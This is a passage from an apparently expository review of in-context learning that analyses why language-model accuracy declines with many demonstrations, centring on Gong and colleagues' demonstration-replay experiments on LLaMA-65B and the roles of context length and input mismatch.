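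An unfamiliar prompt could produce such errors, and so could a very long one that puts the format instruction thousands of tokens before the question. Repeating the instruction just before the question would help distinguish these causes. If the errors then disappeared, the cause would be the instruction's distance from the question, not the list of demonstrations. Reporting the share of unreadable answers at each number of demonstrations would also show how much of a decline remains without them. Few of the studies described so far report this share.

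### Running out of usable context

In *Improving Input-label Mapping with Demonstration Replay for In-context Learning*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2023) unintentionally produced one of the steepest late declines. A language model reads from left to right, so the first demonstration in a prompt can't draw on the later ones. To get round this, they copied every demonstration except the first to the front of the prompt. With four demonstrations, the order was 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4, followed by the question.

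Gong and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-65B with film-review sentences under arbitrary labels. Accuracy levelled off at about 16 demonstrations. With repeated demonstrations in the prompt, it then dropped by 12 points between 24 and 30 demonstrations and by another 25 between 30 and 40. They suggest that accuracy dropped because the model copied the label from a demonstration's first appearance instead of learning the rule, and because the prompt became too long for it.

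The position of the drop fits the second cause well. Forty demonstrations become 79 with the copies, and at roughly 30 tokens each they would take about 2,400 tokens, more than the 2,048-token sequences Meta used to train the original LLaMA models. Copying is a less natural explanation for such a sudden fall, because the prompts contained copies from the start and accuracy had been rising. But the estimate of 30 tokens is rough, and a model could become more likely to copy as the list grows.

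Gong and colleagues restricted attention so that each demonstration could draw on only one copy of every other, and accuracy fell less sharply. This restriction removes the repeated information, but it also halves the text that any token attends to, so either change could explain the improvement. Padding the prompt to the same length with neutral text instead of copies would have separated the two causes.

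The same paper shows how sensitive a model can be to input unlike its training data. Every pretraining sequence began with a special start token. When the restricted attention excluded that token but the demonstrations stayed the same, LLaMA-65B's average accuracy over six tasks fell from 65% to 32%, below the 43% that random guessing would give.

A prompt that exceeds the training length is itself mismatched with the pretraining data, and so, to a lesser degree, is a prompt of a length that was rare in training. This may be why tuning EVALM on longer lists moved its peak to longer prompts, and why models with very long context windows can lose accuracy well before the windows are full. Unlike a mismatch in format, a mismatch in length would affect a novel as much as a list of film reviews. If the demonstrations are made longer and a late decline still starts at the same number of tokens,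 that would point to length. If it still starts at the same number of demonstrations, that would point to the list or its contents. DrICL attributes the decline to noise that builds up from poor demonstrations, which would also make it start at the same number of demonstrations, so this comparison alone couldn't establish that the format is at fault.
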